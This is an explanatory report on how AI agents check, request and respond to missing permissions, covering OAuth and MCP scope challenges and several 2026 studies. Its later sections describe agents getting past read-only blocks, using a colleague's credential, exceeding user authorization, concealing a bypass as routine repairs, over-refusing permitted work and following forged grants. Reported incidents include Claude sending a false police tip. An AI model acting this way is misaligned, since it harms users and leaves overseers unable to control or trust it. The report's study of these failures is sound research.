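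Google built the method mainly so that websites can hide buttons their users aren't allowed to use. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for the version in its notebook service, warns that the query "may 'fail open' without warning", so a fault could make it report permissions the caller doesn't have. If the resource doesn't exist, the method returns an empty list instead of an error, so an agent that misspelt the resource's name would conclude that it had no permissions there.

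### What a scope leaves undecided

A scope in a token limits what a program can do for a user, but the resource's own rules can limit it further. Auth0's *On The Nature of OAuth2’s Scopes* (2018), by Vittorio Bertocci, gives the example of a web app with the scope `Mail.Read` for Microsoft's email service. The app can list the signed-in user's messages, but the service refuses the same call for a colleague's mailbox, even though the token and its scope haven't changed. The service has to consider the user's identity and the mailbox requested as well as the scope.

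The issuer could in theory put every such detail in the token. Bertocci argues that this is rarely practical, because the issuer would have to track every document and every change to its access rules, and even a medium-sized company can have millions of documents. Operating systems don't do this either. On a company network, Windows checks a file's access list when someone opens the file rather than at login.

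According to Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*, an agent that connects to the company's customer database through MCP can see only the records and fields that its user can see. An agent with a scope for reading customer records might therefore get only some of them, and its token wouldn't show which ones.

An enforcement point can also apply its own time limits. Richer and Imbault describe a server that accepts tokens for most calls within an hour of issue, but for certain high-value calls only within five minutes. If the file server treated deletion as a high-value call, the agent, taking five seconds per file, could delete only 60 originals, even with a one-hour token that included delete permission.

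Checking the token can therefore rule out a plan more reliably than it can confirm one. The agent can expect every deletion to fail if no scope in the grant covers deletion, but a particular report may still be locked even if a scope does. To rule out deletion, the agent has to know what its scopes include, because a broad scope such as `reports.manage` might allow deletion without naming it.

### Checking first or handling the error

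Programmers often advise against checking permissions in advance, because the permissions can change before the program acts. Attempting the action and handling any error avoids this problem and also tests every rule that applies, including those a permission query leaves out.

Trying an action without first checking permissions works well for a single action that either happens or doesn't. An agent asked to open one report should try to open it, since a refusal wastes little time and leaves nothing to undo. Checking first would add a call, and the agent would still have to handle a refusal.

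Checking permissions first is better when an early step is only useful if a later one succeeds, as when an agent moves a file by copying it and then deleting the original. It is also better when the work before the blocked step is slow or expensive, or when the person who could grant the missing permission will soon go home. Checking also helps when a refusal doesn't produce an error, because an agent that knows it can't read a user's calendar won't take an empty reply to mean that the user is free.

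The agent can't always test a permission safely by using it. If it tested its delete permission on an original report and succeeded, it would destroy a report it hadn't copied. It could create and delete a test file instead, but that wouldn't always show whether it can delete the originals, because many systems let users delete only the files they created.

For long jobs, the agent should compare the grant with its plan, then copy one report and delete the original before starting on the other 899. If the server's own rules block the deletion, the trial leaves only one duplicate. Even if the trial succeeds, the agent should stop at the first unexpected refusal afterward, because someone may have revoked its permission.

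### Responding to a shortfall

An agent with a shortfall can do the permitted part of the job, change the plan, ask for more, or stop and report.

Doing the permitted part makes sense if that part is useful without the rest. If the analyst wanted a backup, the agent could copy the reports and leave the originals in place. If copying takes four of the five seconds per file, the 900 copies would take exactly an hour, with no safety margin, so the agent would have to renew its grant or leave a few reports for later. If the analyst wanted to empty the folder, the copies would only create work.

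The agent could also change the plan so that someone else does the deleting. It could copy the reports, compare each copy with its original and send the list to the head of department. She would need to agree before the copying started, because otherwise the originals might stay for months.

When an agent changes its plan, the new plan shouldn't have the effect that the issuer refused to allow. For example, if a nightly clean-up program deletes every file on a list the agent can write to, the agent shouldn't add the 900 reports to that list.

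If the agent asks for more access, it should name the permission, the resources, how long it needs them and why. Here, it would ask for permission to delete the 900 originals in /reports and for 90 minutes to do the whole job. It should send the request to someone who can grant it. In this case that is the head of department, because the analyst has no delete permission to pass on.

If nobody can answer, the agent should stop and report which permission is missing, which step needs it, what it has already changed and who could resolve the problem. If it checked its permissions before starting, it can report that it has changed nothing.

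AC4A lets users choose among four responses in advance. When it denies a call, the agent receives an error message, and one of these modes tells it what to do:

| Mode | Response to a denied call |
|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the permission and, if it can, identifies the call that AC4A denied. |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way to avoid the resource, or asks the user how to proceed. |
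| Infer | A language model works out the missing permission, and the user has to approve it. |
| YOLO | A language model works out the missing permission and adds it without approval, and the agent retries until the call succeeds. |

In Ask mode, an agent that runs overnight would wait until morning. Skip mode can let it continue, but working around a missing folder may leave out the most important report. In Infer mode, a model proposes the permission so the user doesn't have to write it, but an attacker might manipulate that model, and users approve most of what agents ask them to approve. Sharma and Grossman describe YOLO mode as providing no security beyond the log it keeps. It would add delete permission for the shared folder, leaving only the file server's own rules to protect the originals.

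A permission added in any of these modes lasts until someone removes it. So if a user lets an agent change one calendar event, an hour later the agent might also be able to delete another event on the same day. Sharma and Grossman suggest permissions that expire after one use, but haven't built them.

The AC4A paper demonstrates the system on a game, a calendar and a flight booking, in scenarios written to trigger refusals. The demonstrations show that the blocking works in those cases, but they don't compare the four modes or measure how often users complete their tasks in each one.

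### Scope challenges in the Model Context Protocol

An agent can ask for a missing permission only if it knows the service's name for that permission. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to reach their tools, has servers supply the name when they refuse a call. The rules are in *Authorization*, part of the July 2026 version of the MCP specification.

Suppose an agent has the scope `staff.read`, which it used to look up who wrote a report. It then calls a tool that moves a report to the archive. The server should refuse with a message like this, shortened here:

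```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="reports.read reports.write reports.delete"
```

This message is a scope challenge. The server should list every scope that the operation requires in one challenge, so that the agent doesn't obtain one permission only to discover that it needs another. The client, which is the software that connects the agent to the server, should then take four steps:

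1. Read the required scopes from the challenge.
2. Combine them with the scopes it requested before.
3. Ask the issuer for a new token with the combined list.
4. Retry the call, but only a few times before treating the refusal as permanent.

In the example, the client would request `staff.read` as well as the three report scopes. If it requested only the scopes in the challenge, the agent could no longer look up staff with the new token.

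In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes what happened when a client left out the second step. He was testing a server made by his company, WunderGraph, with an official MCP example client. The agent read employee records with the scope `employees:read`, then called a tool that required `employees:write`. The client replaced the first scope with the second instead of adding to it. The next call that needed read access failed, so the client requested `employees:read` and lost `employees:write`. The cycle repeated endlessly, and the browser opened each time for a new approval.

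The specification at that time called for servers to repeat the scopes a client already had, so the client could treat each challenge as a complete list. Soormally argued that a server should name only what the current operation needs and the client should keep track of the rest. The July 2026 version divides the work this way, so servers don't have to keep a record of each client's earlier scopes.

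Under the new rule, the client adds the scopes it previously requested, which may include some that the user declined. A user who refused access to the staff directory could be asked for it again when the agent only needs to move a report. Model Context Protocol's security guidance advises clients to remember recent failures so that they don't keep requesting scopes they can't get. A client could use that record to leave out declined scopes unless the current operation requires them.

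The agent needs a retry limit when it requests delete permission on the shared folder. The analyst can't delegate that permission, so each new token would lack it and the server would send the same challenge again. After the first attempt, the agent should recognise that it has to ask someone else.

Clients may also fail to act on a challenge. A user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that Cursor offered no way to approve a missing scope during a session, so the user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. This is a single report about a version from February, before the new specification.

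### Asking once or step by step

A scope challenge covers one operation, and the server has no information about what the agent plans to do next. If the file server had separate tools for copying and deleting, the agent would receive the challenge for delete permission only after copying the first report.

In *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, Jia and Peng (2026) propose that agents collect all the scopes for a job and request them together. In their draft, each tool's description can list the scopes it requires, though MCP doesn't yet standardise this. The agent gathers the scopes for its planned steps, groups them by issuer and removes duplicates. It can also drop a scope that another one includes. For example, if a job reads a document, updates it and creates a calendar event, and `drive.write` includes `drive.read`, the agent requests only `drive.write` and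 `calendar.write`. The user then sees one consent request per issuer instead of one per missing scope.

Jia and Peng argue that this avoids failures partway through a job, but it does so only if the issuer grants everything. Their sequence goes straight from receiving the token to running the job, without comparing the granted scopes with the collected ones. The shared-folder agent could follow every step, ask for all three verbs, receive two and begin copying. The draft does require agents to be able to respond to authorization errors, but by the time an error occurred, the first duplicate would exist. An agent that uses this method should compare the scopes after it receives the token and before it runs the job.

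The draft acknowledges two drawbacks of asking for every permission at once. The agent keeps the permissions for early steps while it carries out later ones, so a stolen token is more useful to a thief. Jia and Peng recommend exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step and revoking it when the job ends. Users may also approve a long list without understanding it. The draft suggests grouping the scopes by step, and perhaps asking for separate confirmation of the riskiest ones. This could help, since Claude Code's users rejected far more plans than individual permission prompts.

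Model Context Protocol's security guidance favours starting with a small set of low-risk scopes and adding others as the agent needs them. It warns that users may abandon a consent screen that lists too many scopes. But if a server's first challenge names no scopes, the client falls back on requesting everything the server advertises. According to the guidance, this lets the issuer and the user decide, because a general-purpose client may not know which scopes matter. The guidance also tells servers not to advertise every scope they have, since the fallback would then request them all.

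An agent should ask together for permissions that depend on one another, and separately for those that don't. For the shared folder, it should ask for read, write and delete in one request before copying anything. If the analyst later decides she wants a summary sent to her colleagues, the agent can ask for permission to send email then. The guidance includes a similar compromise between the two methods, in which a server's challenge adds related scopes that agents commonly use together.

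An agent also can't collect scopes for steps it hasn't planned. If it discovers halfway through a task that it needs access to the staff directory, it has to ask again. Requesting that access just in case would bring back the broad grants that least privilege is meant to prevent.

### Where the check belongs

A developer could give the language model a list of its permissions and tell it to check them before acting. This is easy to set up and can work with services for which no one has written a permission function. For example, a model that reads a service's documentation may correctly guess that `reports.manage` includes deletion.

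Ordinary software is better than a model at the comparison. Subtracting one set from another and comparing two times are simple calculations, and software can repeat them identically before every job. It also receives the issuer's reply directly, so the token never has to enter the model's context, where a malicious instruction could expose it. Software can be wrong too, as the endless loop in Soormally's test shows, but a developer can reproduce such a fault and fix it for every user.

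The model is still needed to write the plan and to judge, for example, that copying files without deleting the originals is worthless to an analyst who wants an empty folder. It makes sense for the model to submit its planned tool calls and for the software to return the shortfall, such as "delete is missing for 900 files". The model then proposes one of the four responses. If the steps of a plan depend on one another, the software can also refuse to start it until it has confirmed permission for every step.

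The file server should decide whether to allow a deletion without relying on the agent to check its own permissions. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the agent could tell it to skip the check. Sharma and Grossman treat the agent as untrusted, whether malicious or mistaken, and AC4A checks its calls outside the model. AC4A's response modes are instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent might ignore. In Ask or Skip mode, it still couldn't make a call that AC4A had blocked.

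The permission queries are unsuitable for enforcement for a similar reason. Red Hat's *Authorization APIs* warns that outside systems shouldn't use the list from SelfSubjectRulesReview to decide access, because it can be outdated or incorrect and lead to confused-deputy problems. An agent can use the list for planning, since a mistake in it could spoil the plan but couldn't give the agent access. Enforcement can't replace the agent's check either, because a file server that correctly allowed every copy and blocked every deletion would still leave 720 duplicates.

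## What language-model agents do when they lack permission

Ordinary software can check whether an agent's plan fits the permissions it was granted, but a language model still decides what to do about the result. Many agents lack this software, so the model alone decides whether a request is permitted and what to do after a refusal. In late 2026, three research groups published measurements of these decisions, and Anthropic described cases from its own testing.

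### Telling a model which scopes it holds

In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) read the code of OpenClaw and three related runtimes, which are programs that connect a model to its tools and to chat channels. They found that none of the four gives the model a list of what the user may do. They then built a benchmark to test how models behave with and without that information.

The benchmark consists of 135 pairs of scenarios, set in a fictional consulting firm with six staff. Both halves of a pair contain the same request, but one fact about authorization differs. A pair based on the shared folder might look like this:

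| | Permitted half | Forbidden half |
|---|---|---|
| Request | delete report 17 | delete report 17 |
| Session's scopes | read, write, delete | read, write |
| Correct response | delete it | refuse |

A model passes only if it responds correctly to both halves. One that always acts would score zero, as would one that always refuses.

In 45 of the pairs, the user asks for the action directly, and the session either permits it or doesn't. In another 45, the request comes from a document written by either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. In the remaining 45, the request comes from a verified colleague's document, and the session's scopes either cover the action or don't.

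Siu and colleagues ran ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, once on each scenario under four conditions, for a total of 10,800 runs. The table shows the average results.

| What the model received | Correct on both halves | Acted on both | Acted on neither | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization information | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| Labels giving each document's author | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% |
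| The session's scopes | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% | 1.6% |
| Labels and scopes | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |

The 5.8% pass rate applies only to models that received no authorization information. The two halves of a pair were identical for these models, so they could pass only by responding differently to the same input. They got pairs backwards nearly as often, so the 5.8% mostly reflects chance. The 55.2% is more informative because it shows that models usually carry out a request when they aren't told whether it is permitted.

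When given labels and scopes, models refused 86% of forbidden requests, up from 40%. But they completed about the same share of permitted requests in every condition, between 61% and 63%.

### Refusing what the grant allows

A model can wrongly refuse to use permissions it holds, which is the opposite of a program assuming it received everything it asked for. For example, the shared-folder agent could hold all three permissions and still leave the originals in place because the reports looked confidential.

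Siu and colleagues reviewed 500 failures on permitted requests. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive (personnel data, for example) and didn't mention authorization. In 12%, it claimed that an authorization was missing when the runtime hadn't indicated this. Such claims made up 4% of the failures when models had only the document labels and 15% when they also had the list of scopes, because some models misread it.

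Not every failure was a deliberate refusal. With labels and scopes, 15% of the failures on permitted requests were runs that reached the test's limit of five turns, some of them after the agent tried to read a file that the test didn't provide. Excluding the runs that reached the limit raises the completion rate from 62.9% to 66.7%.

The models behind the average also differ widely. With full information, GPT-5.4 and three others refused 98% to 100% of forbidden requests but completed only 33% to 61% of permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of permitted requests but refused only 32% of forbidden ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall result, passing 64.4% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 31.9% of permitted requests without authorization information and 60.0% with it, so telling a cautious model what it is allowed to do can make it more useful.

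### Adding a runtime check

A runtime can also block forbidden calls itself. Siu and colleagues calculated the effect of a perfect check by taking the runs with labels and scopes and counting every forbidden half as correct. This raised the pass rate from 49.3% to 62.9%, and the 13.6-point gain equals the share of pairs in which the model had acted on both halves. The check can't fix the other failures because it can't make a call that the model never attempted.

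Once the check is in place, the information in the prompt makes little difference to the average. Models without that information would pass 61.0% of pairs. But an agent that knows its permissions can also decide not to start a job it couldn't finish, and the benchmark doesn't measure this important benefit because each scenario tests a single action.

The check is also easier to build when the answer depends on the session's permissions, which the runtime can look up, than when it depends on who wrote a document, because the runtime then has to trace which text led the model to make the call. For pairs that depend on who wrote a document, the calculated result is an upper limit on what a real check could achieve.

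Another weakness of putting the grant in the prompt is that a model may follow a forged one. In tests that placed a forged label or grant inside a document, models followed it in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 followed 9 of 15 forged grants. The forgeries were simple, and an attacker who adapted them to a particular model might succeed more often.

### When the system allows more than the user does

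An agent can't decide what to do from a correct list of scopes alone, because its tools may allow more than its user wants. For example, a user might ask an agent to suggest which emails she could delete. The agent needs access to her mailbox, and its token may well allow deletion, but she has asked only for suggestions.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, present AuthorizationBench, which tests whether agents exceed their authorization. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. For each task, they listed the actions that would exceed the user's authorization. The test environment doesn't block those actions, and the agent can always finish the task without them, so whether it stays within its authorization is its own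 choice.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop with its tools. They did 6,864 runs across the 24 configurations.

Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one configuration of GLM 5.3. It also varied with the harness: GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorization in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

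Agents took unauthorized actions in 1,209 (19.1%) of the 6,327 runs in which they completed the task, so completing a task did not show that an agent had stayed within its permissions. In one run, a user wanted help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent found the right fix but also posted some of her sensitive code on the forum from her account.

The next table compares how often agents exceeded their authorization in different circumstances.

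| Comparison | Rate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | low: 19.3% | high: 19.1% |
| Direct harm from the unauthorized action | yes: 17.9% | no: 20.8% |
| Source of pressure | malicious instruction: 17.6% | ordinary circumstances: 23.5% |
| Asked the user before finishing | yes: 14.0% | no: 21.6% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. The third row covers 87 pairs of tasks and suggests that defences against malicious text would leave much of the problem unsolved. Agents can also overstep because of ordinary features of a task, such as something in the user's instructions or settings.

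Asking may not have caused the better behaviour in the last row, because agents chose when to ask, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. The simulated user refused every proposal that went beyond the authorization. Real users approve most of the permission prompts they see, so they would probably refuse less reliably.

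Zhang and colleagues built every task in their benchmark from a case in which an agent had already exceeded its authorization, and added pressure to do so again. They overstate their result when they write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorization in one of them, because everyday tasks may produce a lower rate. But the benchmark counts only the unauthorized actions on its lists, so it may undercount them.

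### After a refusal

An agent that is refused permission gets a clearer signal than one whose tools allow everything. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) examined what coding agents do after a refusal.

Lim and Neo took 100 recorded sessions in which people had worked with a coding agent, and cut each one off partway. The model under test then continued the session as the agent, while a second model played the user and wrote the results of the agent's tool calls. A judge model read the whole session but scored only the new part. Lim and Neo tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three scenarios, for 900 audits in total. They later repeated one scenario with an added rule.

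| Scenario | What the judge counted | Lowest of the three models | Highest of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has to edit a file and gets a read-only error | acting to get past the block | 87 of 100 | 94 of 100 (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| The same, with a written rule against changing read-only files | acting to get past the block | 0 of 100 | 13 of 100 (Kimi K3) |
| The issuer's equivalent rejects the agent's credential, and a colleague's is within reach | using the colleague's credential | 1 of 100 | 6 of 100 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
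| The user only asks questions | changing files anyway | 6 of 100 | 31 of 100 (Kimi K3) |

Without the written rule, agents left the read-only block alone in only 6 to 13 of 100 runs. They often tried again when a first attempt failed, and in one run Kimi K3 made six attempts. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that agents often switch to higher-privilege tools after an error.

The agents may have taken the error for a fault they were supposed to repair. The written rule removed that ambiguity, and both GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped trying to get past the block. Zero in 100 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%, but the change is far too large to be chance. Kimi K3 sometimes acknowledged the rule and tried anyway.

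For the shared folder, this suggests that a bare refusal isn't enough. The file server could say in its error message that the owner has withheld delete permission and that the agent should stop and ask her. But the experiment tested a rule in the project's instructions, so it doesn't show whether an error message would work as well.

The low figures for the colleague's credential also need some caution, because in several of those runs the agent never came across the credential and so could not misuse it. In one run where DeepSeek V4 Pro did use it, the simulated user objected that the work now appeared under her colleague's name. The agent then used the colleague's account again to undo what it had done, without asking the user how she wanted to proceed.

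Lim and Neo didn't measure how often agents disclosed what they had done, but their examples differ in this respect. GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed a file's protection after recognising that it was deliberate, and described its steps as routine repairs. It continued for another sixty messages without telling the user that the protection was gone. DeepSeek V4 Pro, asked only how feasible a change would be, replied that it had already made it, so the user could at least reverse it.

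Most of the behaviour was mild. Each audit was scored from 1 (least concerning) to 10 for how far the agent went beyond its instructions. The three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten audits scored 1.

### Cases from Anthropic's testing

Agents have also continued past restrictions in real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and exceeding the limits of its own web-fetching tool. In the last two cases, Claude got around a limit instead of stopping at it.

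Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests. Sending a false tip shows ability without permission, since an online form can accept a submission from someone with no legitimate reason to send one.

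Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It has since cut off live web access during its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

These cases don't show how often Claude respects a restriction, because Anthropic's report describes examples of unintended actions and would not include a run in which Claude met a restriction and stopped. Estimating that rate would require counting all the restrictions Claude met, including those it respected.

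Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents as severe. That total doesn't give a useful rate either, because many of the transcripts come from work in which the model had no access to outside systems.

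The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with real internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An exercise in breaking into systems encourages a model to look for ways past obstacles, so the rate for office work could be very different.

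### Knowing, respecting and reporting a limit

An agent can fail at the shared-folder job because it doesn't know it lacks delete permission, because it knows but tries to delete the reports anyway, or because it stops without telling the analyst which permission it lacks. The experiments suggest that these failures have different causes and need different remedies.

The read-only scenario most clearly shows the difference between knowing a rule and following it. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped their attempts once they had a written rule, so they had probably misunderstood the block. Kimi K3 sometimes quoted the rule and still broke it. Better information alone wouldn't fix that, so the file server has to enforce the limit for a model like Kimi K3.

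SudoBench's score doesn't show whether a model that acts on a forbidden request misread the scopes or ignored them. GPT-5.4 refused nearly every forbidden request but also failed many permitted ones, which shows that a model can respect its limits without using its grant properly.

Reporting has received the least attention. A model passes the forbidden half of a SudoBench pair by not making the call, even if it then falsely tells the user that it did. A judge model found that about 90% of refusals mentioned the relevant authorization information, so most refusals were for the right reason. But none of the three studies measured how often agents fully report the shortfall to the user.

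### Test conditions, judges and the age of the models

All three studies used artificial settings. SudoBench never carries out the model's calls. AuthorizationBench uses simulated services and gives agents five minutes per task. An agent that runs overnight has more chances to be refused permission, and there may be nobody available to answer its questions.

A model that recognises a test may also behave differently. Lim and Neo's method addresses this by starting from real sessions. In a check of 90 audits, a judge model picked the audit as the more realistic of two transcripts 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions. The model under test expressed suspicion that it was being tested in only five of the 900 audits, though it could have suspected this without writing it down.

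The studies rely on model judges to different degrees. SudoBench's main scores don't need one, because software can check whether the model made the call. AuthorizationBench used Claude Opus 5.5 to decide whether agents had exceeded their authorization. A person labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's decisions and agreed with it on 97. Errors at that rate could shift the 19.2% somewhat, but couldn't explain most of it.

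The continuation audits rely most heavily on models. DeepSeek V4 Flash played the user, wrote the tool results and judged the outcome, and one of the three tested models came from the same company. A human reviewer agreed with the judge in all eight read-only cases they could decide, and in seven of ten cases where the user had only asked questions. They disagreed about edits to comments and documents, which the judge was told to count and the reviewer didn't count. The figure of 31 in 100 for Kimi K3 therefore includes some changes that many users would consider trivial.

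None of the three studies covers the newest models available in December 2026. Siu and colleagues ran their tests in April and May, on models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The other two studies used later models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, but OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer ones since. The studies' percentages are best read as evidence about kinds of failure, since a newer model could improve at refusing forbidden requests without improving at completing permitted ones. The Siu and Zhang teams have published their tasks and code, so other researchers can test newer models on them.
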